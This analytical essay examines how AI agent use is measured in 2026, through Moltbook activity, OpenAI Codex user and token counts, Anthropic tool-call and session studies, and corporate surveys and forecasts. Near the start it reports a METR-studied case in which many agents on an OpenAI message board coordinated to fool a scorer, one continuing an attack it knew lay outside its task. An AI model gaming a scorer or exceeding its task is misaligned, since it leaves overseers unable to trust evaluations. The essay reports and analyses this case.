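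An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be carrying out a person's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose file tells it to preach about lobsters every four hours will do so without further instruction. The share of activity that people shaped in some way is therefore larger than Li's 54.8%, and probably close to 100%.

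### Group, crowd or imitation

Agents on Moltbook showed little behavior that would take a group agent to explain. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than forming part of a longer exchange, and that agents reciprocated comments far less often than people do on human social networks. Li also cites a study in which about a third of the messages were copies of popular templates. Imitation and human direction account for most of this behavior. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open the possibility that agents have a social life so unlike ours that such measures miss it, but that would need separate evidence.

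The board at OpenAI is a harder case because each explanation fits part of it. Two agents separately thought of setting up a personal mailbox, about five hours apart, which suggests that agents with similar dispositions were responding to the same problem. Later, another agent looked at a mailbox a peer had just set up and copied the idea. Imitation also seems to have affected decisions about right and wrong. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued anyway, giving "peers doing it" as one reason.

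Neither similarity nor imitation explains the division of labour well. Similar agents that do not coordinate tend to collide, as the 18 agents that used the same branch name did. On the board, agents took different parts of a job, warned one another about duplicated work and waited for permission. For a few days, the aim of fooling the scorer predicted most of what hundreds of them did, and that kind of predictability is roughly what it takes for a group to count as an agent.

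However, that aim came from the members' own tasks. If a fallen tree stops a train, the passengers may organise themselves to move it, with a leader and a plan, because each of them wants to get home. Most of the agents had a similar reason to cooperate. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so their apparent sacrifices are weaker evidence of loyalty to the group than they seem. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Researchers could test for loyalty by giving some agents solvable tasks and seeing whether they still took such risks for the others.

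It is also unclear whether the group could outlast its members. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. The remaining agents developed a way to sign messages to prevent impersonation. After 13 July, a new set of agents found the board and adopted the signatures, but METR examined events only up to the end of that day, so it did not establish whether they also adopted the group's aim.

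## What usage records show about how often agents run

The number of agents registered on Moltbook was a poor indicator of how many were active or how many people controlled them. The same problem affects, on a larger scale, estimates of how widely people use agents overall. The companies that sell agents have the best records, but they count users, tokens, tool calls or minutes, depending on what their systems log.

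The companies also benefit from reporting high usage. The Next Web points out that every statistic in OpenAI's main study of Codex comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) discloses that two of its six authors, from Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI. But nobody outside the company has the logs, and some of the figures are much less flattering than the headlines about them.

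### Counting users

According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), more than 5 million people used Codex each week in early June 2026. Developers were the largest group, and about a fifth were other knowledge workers, who mostly wanted things like reports and spreadsheets.

In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for multi-step office tasks. Less than two weeks later, it announced 10 million weekly users for the two products together. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) describes this figure as self-reported and not a count of paying customers. By 29 September the total had passed 35 million, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. That was about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly user count at the time, which was about 1.2 billion, a figure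 also given in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

The number of users rose sevenfold in under four months, which is very fast, but the June figure covers one product and the September figure covers two. Some of the 30 million extra users may never have used Codex. The weekly count also doesn't measure how much each person uses the agents, so someone who has ChatGPT Work tidy a single spreadsheet counts the same as a programmer who keeps five agents running all week.

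Growth rates need to be read with even more care. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports growth since August 2025 of 137 times for individual customers and 189 times for customers in organisations, counting only people who do not mainly use Codex to develop software. These multiples are large mainly because the starting numbers were small. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* puts the share of OpenAI's organisational users who used Codex in August 2025 at just above zero.

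The method may also exaggerate the growth. Johnston and colleagues sorted users into developers and non-developers by what they did with Codex in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then traced each group back in time. Someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and stopped using it by Christmas had no activity in those 30 days to sort. If the researchers left such people out, they undercounted the early users and overstated the growth.

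User counts will probably become harder to interpret. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computers and take on ongoing responsibilities. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as watching for flats within a budget, or noticing that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300 and starting a refund request once the user approves. Dots have been available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and business plans since 2 December, and OpenAI switches them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise.

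iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, so a great many people now have access to a Dots agent. But a Plus subscriber still has to create a dot, and an employee whose company has switched dots on may ignore them. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* explains that a dot can start its own Codex or ChatGPT Work threads, and this work counts towards the user's limits. If OpenAI's user statistics follow the same rule, a person who has never opened Codex could be counted as a weekly Codex user because their dot opened it.

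### Counting tokens

Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over the same 28 days using two measures. The first was the share of people using either product who used Codex at least once. The second was the share of output tokens, the tokens a model writes, that came from Codex. In June 2026, the two shares were very different.

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
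|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | Fewer than 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Both columns can be right because Codex users produce far more tokens than other people. Suppose that a share *u* of users produces a share *t* of the tokens. The average person in that group then produces this many times as much as the average person outside it:

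ratio = (*t* ÷ *u*) ÷ ((1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

For organisations, the ratio is (0.633 ÷ 0.173) ÷ (0.367 ÷ 0.827), or about 8. For individuals, it depends heavily on the exact share of users who used Codex: about 20 if the share was 1%, and about 28 if it was 0.7%. These are minimum figures, because Codex users also use ChatGPT, but the calculation assigns all of ChatGPT's tokens to people who never used Codex, which overstates their use.

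The same imbalance appears between people with the same job. The average engineer in an organisation produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens that these engineers produced. For lawyers in organisations, the corresponding figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Such a gap would arise if, for example, three engineers used only ChatGPT and produced 10,000 tokens each, while a fourth used only Codex and produced 225,000. Their average Codex share would be 25%, but Codex would account for 88% of their combined tokens.

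Someone could therefore use the same records to report either that agents do most of the work in organisations or that most employees never use one. OpenAI's staff are the exception. Their average share was above 85%, and 99.8% of the company's tokens came from Codex. Johnston and colleagues present this as a view of what happens when cost and training are no obstacle, and warn that it is not typical. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, and the company ran training sessions to encourage them.

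The gap in usage between companies is widening too. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares the top tenth of its enterprise customers, ranked by output tokens per active user, with those in the middle. The top group produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. Ranking companies by tokens guarantees some gap but does not explain why it tripled.

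A share of tokens is also a poor guide to how many tasks agents do, because agents write at such length. If an ordinary chat reply takes 500 tokens and an agent's task takes 50,000, then a product mix with 16.5% of its tokens from agents would contain about one agent task for every 500 chat replies. Those lengths are invented, but any realistic ones would point the same way. (A count of input tokens would probably favour agents even more. Codex sends the whole record of a run again at every call, so if each of ten calls adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 55,000 tokens in all.)

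Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) also notes that output tokens are not the same as completed work or economic value. OpenAI found that its median researcher produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and its median customer support employee 32 times as many, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI did 56 times as much research. An agent that tries to install the same library forty times, as some agents on CORE-Bench more or less did, produces many tokens but little completed work.

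### Counting tool calls

A tool call is closer than a token to the ordinary idea of an agent doing something. It also moves a lot of agent activity out of the products that companies call agents. In the week before 11 June 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, and so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. (A turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the system stops working on it.)

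ChatGPT therefore has more turns that use tools than Codex does if it has more than about three times as many turns overall. So few of OpenAI's individual customers use Codex that ChatGPT almost certainly has many more turns than that, unless Codex users send dozens of times as many messages as everyone else. If an agent is loosely defined as a model that uses tools in a loop, the most common agent in OpenAI's records may well be the ordinary chatbot looking something up. About four in ten Codex turns used no tool, so people also use Codex as a chatbot.

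*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude. Anthropic's researchers had Claude label each call by field, risk, degree of autonomy and signs of human control.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each accounted for no more than a few per cent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

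These percentages are reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the sample is a tiny part of the traffic. Multiplying the 0.8% by the 27% of calls with no visible human would not reliably show how many irreversible actions agents take alone, because people may watch dangerous actions more closely than the rest, or they may have automated the jobs that involve sending things.

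Humans were less involved in more complex work. They were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, which seems right.

One of the most autonomous groups of calls, at 8.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, consisted of automated checks on whether a computer system was working properly. Its average risk score was 1.1, close to the minimum. Another of the most autonomous groups placed cryptocurrency trades, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic also believes that many of the riskiest calls, such as apparent thefts of data, came from people testing models.

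Sampling by tool call also biases the results toward jobs that take many calls. A coding agent might make 200 calls to edit and test files for one job, while a customer service agent makes two, one to look up an order and one to send a reply. The coding job is then a hundred times as likely to appear in the sample. The figure of nearly half for software therefore shows that software agents make a lot of calls, not that half of all agents write software. Anthropic can't easily correct for this because it can't reliably link separate API requests into the runs they belong to.

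### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions because it makes both the model and the scaffold. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. Although the agent can work for hours, most turns took less than a minute.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that models could already work more autonomously than people let them, and that users were slowly learning to trust them with more autonomy.

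That reading is reasonable, but turn length also depends on the model's speed, how the agent divides the work, and the mix of users. A faster model does the same job in less time, and an agent that splits a 40-minute job among four subagents might finish in ten minutes. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of Claude Code users doubled within about a month. Anthropic thinks the new users may explain part of the decline, along with people leaving their hobby projects and returning to work after the holidays. If so, the new users could also be hiding a continuing increase in turn length among established users.

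Johnston and colleagues at OpenAI added up the hours that each person's Codex agents were active in a day, so five agents working side by side for an hour count as five hours. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex ran it for 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent average was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock. That average had risen by almost 88% since early April.

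Some of these hours are waiting time. The researchers removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, because an agent silent for that long has usually stopped to wait for its user. They kept shorter gaps, so a 20-minute wait for a user to answer a question could be counted as 20 minutes of activity.

Outside OpenAI, people used Codex far less. Most did not even run two agents at once.

| Most agents running at once during one week in June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
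|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Two or more | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

At some point that week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once. The count is taken at each person's busiest moment and includes only agents in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Someone who once started a second thread while the first was still finishing would appear in the second row, even if they used one agent for the rest of the week.

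The size of a task does not show how long an agent runs, since an agent may take ten minutes to do what would take a person all day. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request, using a 0.1% sample of individual customers who had let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

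"At least one" is a weak standard because people who make more requests are more likely to meet it. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who makes 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making such a request, and someone who makes 30 has about a 26% chance. More frequent use of Codex could therefore raise the share a lot. It probably does not explain the whole twelvefold rise, but the figure mixes larger tasks with more frequent use. The figure is also based on what users requested, whether or not Codex finished the job.

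### Who supplies the goal

Users usually stay involved while language-model agents work, although the early agents were meant to run without them after setup. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

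The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions between prompts instead of 10.

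Herd compared a chatbot's user to the executive function of a brain and thought that AutoGPT's script had taken over that role. In the typical coding session of 2026, the user still fills most of it. The goal persists from one turn to the next partly because the user keeps restating it, correcting it and deciding what comes next. Such a system can look very steady even if the model and scaffold have little unity over time of their own. The experiments in which agents ran a shop or a fund for months tested them under conditions that most users never create.

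Users who knew more about their subject gave Claude more to do. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt in sessions that the classifier rated as expert, compared with about five in novice sessions, and wrote about five times as much. The expertise did not have to be in programming. An accountant who had never used Python but could state exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

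Anthropic's strictest measure of success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. By that measure, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. By a looser measure that includes partial success, the figures were 77% and about 91%. A count of completed jobs could therefore be two thirds or a tenth lower than a count of sessions, depending on the measure.

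People seem to supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead step in when they see a problem.

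Another possible explanation is that experienced users may bring harder tasks, as the same study found that people interrupt more often when tasks are complex. Slow, stuck or excessive behaviour by Claude also accounted for 17% of interruptions, and these have little to do with careful oversight. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day.

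On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. An agent that stops to ask is less autonomous in one sense, but it may pursue the user's goal more faithfully than one that guesses and continues.

When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. A second model now reviews most actions by default, so a higher rate of automatic approval would not be evidence that people had come to trust agents more.

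More users are also storing instructions for later sessions. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used a "skill", a reusable set of instructions and tools, rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. A team that writes its reporting rules into a skill gives each session the same procedure, which can help separate sessions behave alike. But these figures also include the use of skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, which doesn't create a lasting routine.

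### Traces in public code

Independent researchers can look for agents on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. Some coding agents can be identified because they submit pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from their own accounts or add a line crediting the model. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

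A signature crediting an agent is weak evidence of how the work was done. According to Amplifying, a website that tracks publicly credited work by coding agents, its data are a sample and do not measure total usage or market share. Nobody has checked that the tool named in a signature ran. The signature may name a model but not the scaffold around it, and it does not show that the agent worked alone, since a person may have written half of the change and approved every line of the rest.

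Public GitHub counts also miss some of the work agents do. A programmer can submit an agent's change under their own name without crediting the agent, and outsiders cannot search a company's private code. If an agent's developers start adding a credit by default, its visible activity will jump even if nobody is using it more. The doubling on GitHub probably reflects a real increase, because the companies' own records show one over the same months, but the GitHub data alone cannot establish how large it was.

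If a pull request was merged, somebody, or possibly another agent, decided to accept its code into the project, but the code may still be wrong.

### Stars, downloads and OpenClaw

AutoGPT and OpenClaw are free programs that people run on their own computers, so no company has a complete record of their use. Journalists and enthusiasts often cite a project's GitHub stars instead, but these are bookmarks. Someone can star a project without installing it, and the star remains if they lose interest. The total mostly measures how many people have heard of the project and liked the idea.

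Download counts are only a slightly better measure of how often agents run. One person may download a program onto three computers and again for each update, and an automated system that rebuilds its software every night may download a new copy each time. But a company could also download a program once and run a thousand agents from that copy. Large download figures tend to follow publicity. Business Standard reports that Meta's agent Muse had millions of downloads in September 2026, which shows strong interest but not how many people were still using it in October.

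Even a confirmed installation may do little. By default, OpenClaw runs its agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. (The interval of four hours or more on Moltbook came from that site's instructions to agents.) If an owner sets up an agent and gives it nothing to do, it still runs 24 or 48 times a day. A count of active installations would include it, and so would a count of tool calls if it checks an empty inbox each time.

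The companies that supply the models could measure the use of these programs most directly. But OpenClaw users can choose among several suppliers, so each company would have only part of the record, and none would have a record of models that run on users' own computers. Moltbook gave outsiders an unusual view of many OpenClaw agents in one place, but about eight times as many agents had registered there as had posted or commented. Counts of stars or downloads are probably no more accurate as measures of use.

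### One day in four units

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In the table below, one person has ChatGPT look up a train time, another has a typical session with Claude Code, and a third has a dot check property listings once an hour. The coding row is approximate because it combines Anthropic's figures for turns, actions, words and time. The other two rows are invented.

| | Users | Output tokens | Tool calls | Time spent working | Time switched on |
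|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT looks up a train | 1 | 300 | 1 | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Claude Code session | 1 | 13,000 | 40 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Dot checks listings hourly | 1 | 1,200 | 24 | 4 minutes | 24 hours |

All three count equally as users. The coding session produces about 90% of the tokens but only about 60% of the tool calls. The dot does slightly more work than the coding agent by active time, and accounts for nearly the whole day by time switched on.

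The best unit depends on the purpose of the count. A company planning data centres needs to count tokens, including those that models take as input. A union that wants to know how many of its members work with agents needs to count users. Among OpenAI's customers, that share was still only about 3% in September 2026, even though Codex already accounted for most of the tokens in organisations by June. Someone worried about agents that send money or delete files needs to count those actions and check how many a person approved.

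Unattended hours would be the most useful unit for judging whether agents have lasting goals, because it is harder for a system to keep to its task when nobody is there to restate it. Active hours are only a rough substitute. The median OpenAI employee may have been watching for all 2.5 hours, but most of the 71 hours at the top must have been unattended, since nobody can watch for more than 24 hours in a day.

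Usage records contain the least information about non-interactive use. Johnston and colleagues excluded non-interactive turns, such as those that a script starts in bulk, from their running times. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions also covers only interactive ones, though the company says that non-interactive sessions make up a substantial share of activity. Its API sample includes agents that run with no user present, but only as single tool calls, which don't show how long an agent had been running.

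## Surveys and forecasts of agent use

A company may buy agents from several suppliers and build others itself, so its managers can sometimes describe its total use better than any one supplier can. But a manager answering a survey has to decide what "using agents" means and then estimate what thousands of colleagues do. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the reported share of companies using agents ranged from 1% to 62%.

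### Why the company figures differ

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%.

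In September, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG gave a figure of 62% for large US companies. Its rival Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives that spring and found that 15% of their organisations had large-scale, coordinated use. The lowest figure comes from a telephone survey for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16% of businesses used some kind of AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses.

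| Survey | Whose organisations | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, September 2026 | Large US companies | Building, testing or deploying agents | 62% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large organisations | Over $1 billion in revenue, worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one part of the business | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, smaller organisations | Under $1 billion in revenue, worldwide | Same | 22% |
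| Deloitte, spring 2026 | US organisations already piloting agents or further along | Many agents coordinated across the business | 15% |
| DSIT, early 2025 | UK businesses with at least five staff | Using agentic AI | About 1% |

Wording explains much of the spread in survey figures. KPMG describes its 62% both as companies that reported deploying agents and as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them. A company that is only testing an agent fits the second description but not the first. This distinction soon disappears when others repeat the number. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) describes the companies as "deploying or developing" agents, but its headline implies that all of them are deploying them.

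The two highest figures may not conflict. If Tinkoff and colleagues had also counted large organisations that were only piloting or experimenting with agents, their 40% would have been 73%, which is higher than KPMG's figure.

"Scaling" is also a fairly broad category. An organisation counted if it was scaling agents in a single business function, and the term describes a stage, so it could cover ten agents or ten thousand. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives much lower shares for individual functions. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing.

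Deloitte's 15% may be too high in one respect and too low in another as a measure of agent use. Deloitte left out every organisation that had not reached the pilot stage. In McKinsey's sample, more than two fifths had not, even among large organisations. If Deloitte left out the same proportion, its 15% would be less than a tenth of all large companies. But Deloitte would not have counted a firm that relies heavily on coding agents if it had no system for coordinating agents across departments.

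Survey results also depend on who answers. Among McKinsey's respondents who used AI in their own jobs, about 44% were top executives. They know what their company has announced and paid for, but they may not know how many employees have used it.

### The sponsors' interests

KPMG, Deloitte and McKinsey all advise companies on adopting AI, and the web page with KPMG's 62% figure also offers readers help with generative AI. Their interpretations of their numbers therefore deserve scrutiny, though this business interest is no reason to think they invent the numbers.

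KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported that 42% of organisations had deployed agents, up from 11% two quarters earlier, and called this a sign that AI had crossed a critical threshold. The figure fell to 26% the next quarter. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) said the fall did not match what the firm saw among leading companies, and suggested that executives had become stricter about what they called an agent.

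That explanation could well be right, but then the 42% was partly a product of loose definitions, and the 62% may be too. The survey behind the 26% also covered only 130 leaders. In a random sample of that size, chance alone can move a result by eight or nine points either way, which could account for some of the fall but probably not all.

KPMG's figures for multi-agent systems are harder to reconcile. In June, its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reported that the share of organisations coordinating multiple agents had doubled from 9% to 18%. In September, KPMG put the share at 25%, up from 6% in each of the previous two quarters. Unless the firm changed what it was counting, one of these accounts of the trend is wrong.

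### Workers and official statistics

Most surveys of workers cover AI in general, so someone who has a chatbot fix the grammar in an email counts as a user. They still give an upper limit on how many workers use agents. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. People who work with agents every day must be among the 16%, unless they don't realise that their software uses AI.

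Official figures for businesses are lower than the consultants'. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026. So KPMG's 62%, even read as loosely as possible, can't describe American businesses in general, most of which are small.

The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several such estimates and found that they varied widely. At the end of 2025, the share of US firms using AI was 18% in one survey and 78% in another. The first survey counted every firm equally, while the second weighted firms by their number of employees, so both figures can be correct. Suppose that 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 firms have 500 each, and that 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI. Then 17% of the firms use AI, but those firms employ 69% of the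 workers.

Weighting explains only part of the difference between the surveys, because they also asked different people. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) notes that estimates tend to be high when surveys ask senior executives whether their firm uses any AI at all, and lower when they ask about direct use by workers or departments. Its own survey found that 35% of UK businesses with at least 10 staff used AI in June 2026, about three times the share in late 2023. Only 10% of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive.

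In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its survey question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Poleg, who charts the Bureau's figures, marks a break at that date. A single trend line through both periods would overstate how fast adoption grew.

In much of the AI use that these surveys record, a person still does the job. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of US firms using AI used it only to help with tasks that people already did. About 117,000 businesses responded, although roughly nine in ten of those asked did not.

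### Why buyers might want agents

One argument that agents will spread predates AutoGPT. Some people had proposed making AI safer by building only tools, which supply information and leave every action to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that such tools would be under constant pressure to become agents, for two reasons.

First, a person who checks an agent's work slows it down. If an agent takes ten minutes to draft an order to a supplier and an employee takes five minutes to check it, the order takes fifteen minutes. A new model that drafts the order in one minute cuts the total to six, five of which are the employee's check. A competitor that skips the check finishes in one minute. As models get faster, a company therefore gains more by removing the person.

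Gwern's second reason is that agents should be better even at purely intellectual work. A system that can choose what to look up, which calculation to run and how long to spend on a hard question should do better than one that only processes what it is given. This part of the argument has held up very well, since developers now train even ordinary chatbots to work this way.

The argument about speed leaves out what the employee is there for. A check is worth making if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents:

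cost of a check < chance of a serious mistake × loss from that mistake

If the employee's five minutes cost $5, the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of orders, and each mistake costs $500, then the check saves an average of $10 per order and is worth making. If a better model makes mistakes in 0.5% of orders, the check saves only $2.50, and the company would do better without it. This assumes that the employee catches every mistake, which is optimistic. So competition pushes companies towards unattended agents only once the agents are reliable enough for the job.

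The engineer Eric Drexler set out an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each using limited time and resources to complete a bounded task. One service might translate a contract, another design a pump, and a third test the design. The work of improving AI could be divided the same way, with separate services to collect data, train models and evaluate them. Together, the services could do everything a general agent might do, without any single system needing a lasting goal. Drexler accepted that people could build a general agent but saw little reason for them to want one, since buyers want the results of specific tasks.

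Hand-offs between services are the weak point because information can get lost in them. In one case, a subagent researched the wrong student because it lacked the word "Harvard". A single system that keeps track of the whole project avoids this problem. Some jobs, such as watching for a flat to rent or running a shop, also have no natural end, and people who pay for those want a system that keeps working.

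Agents in use today partly fit both Gwern's and Drexler's accounts. A coding agent chooses its own actions, as Gwern predicted, but it usually starts on request and stops within minutes, much like one of Drexler's services. Growing sales of coding agents are therefore poor evidence about who was right. Their main disagreement is over whether buyers gain by putting many tasks under one lasting goal. Andon Labs is trying this with its shops, which have mostly lost money so far.

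### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2023, days after AutoGPT appeared, Herd predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that within a year the internet would be full of language-model bots "thinking" up things to do and doing them. That did not happen, and the agents that METR tested in 2023 could barely complete simple errands. The closest thing to what Herd predicted was probably Moltbook, which opened almost two years after the deadline, and much of its activity turned out to come from people.

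Herd revisited the predictions after reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had appeared, and judged that progress had been "a bit slower" than expected. That understates the miss, since the forecast's deadline had already passed. Herd explained that models did not reason well step by step until developers trained them to, and that agents struggled to read web pages until models could process images. Herd had relied on a clever wrapper, but both improvements required changes to the model itself.

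The same reassessment contained a new prediction that work on agents would speed up because the large companies were turning to them. The companies' usage records for 2026 support this prediction.

In a widely repeated forecast from June 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Gartner's announcement gave rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls as the reasons. In repeating the forecast, Deloitte writes that the projects will fail because old computer systems can't support them, while Blake blames unclear value and poor governance.

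The forecast's deadline is a year away, but there are early signs of cutbacks. PPC Land (2026) reports that in a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders worldwide, published in June, nearly half said their organisation had narrowed, delayed or paused its use of agents after running costs began to exceed the value produced. This doesn't confirm the forecast, because pausing a project isn't the same as cancelling it, and one company may have dozens of projects. Use could also grow even if the forecast comes true. For example, if companies cancel 40 of 100 projects and start 200 others, they end up with 260.

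In its second forecast, from August 2025, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents built for particular tasks by the end of 2026, up from under 5%. That deadline is weeks away. Surveys of companies cannot show whether the forecast is right, because Gartner was counting software products. An accounting program with an agent would count even if no customer ever switched the agent on.

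Businesses' forecasts about themselves are easier to check. TechInformed describes a working paper in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the number of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the number that did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were far more accurate, with just over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it two quarters later. The change of wording in November 2025 makes this comparison less reliable. Many individual firms could also have been wrong, with their errors cancelling out in the totals.

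Executives have done worse at predicting AI's effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported such a decline. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded does not explain it. In the later survey, 39% expected a decline.

That record is a reason to discount Deloitte's longer forecasts. A quarter of the leaders it surveyed expect most agents to coordinate across departments within two years, and 58% expect it within four. The four-year prediction is easy to make because no one has had to budget for it yet.

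### What slows use and what speeds it

Cost limits the use of agents, even though the price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Blake cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between late 2022 and late 2024. But agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and companies want the best models for difficult work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that one respondent in five worked for an organisation that had limited its use of AI because of running costs. Among organisations that got the most value from AI, 18% had limited their use of coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of the others.

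Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Agents do often recover, so the drop is smaller in practice, but a modest gain in reliability can still make a useless product useful.

Security is a different kind of barrier because the risk grows as agents become more useful. An agent that can read the customer database and send email can do more work than one that can do neither, but it can also do more damage. In the survey reported in KPMG's January release, 80% of leaders named cybersecurity as the greatest barrier to their AI strategy, and 60% did not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight.

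Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. Consistent with this, only 16% of Deloitte's respondents thought their business processes were ready for agents, and 72% said that a lack of unified, accessible data was holding them back. An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesigning the work was too expensive, and that adding agents to the existing process was the only way to show a return within three to six months.

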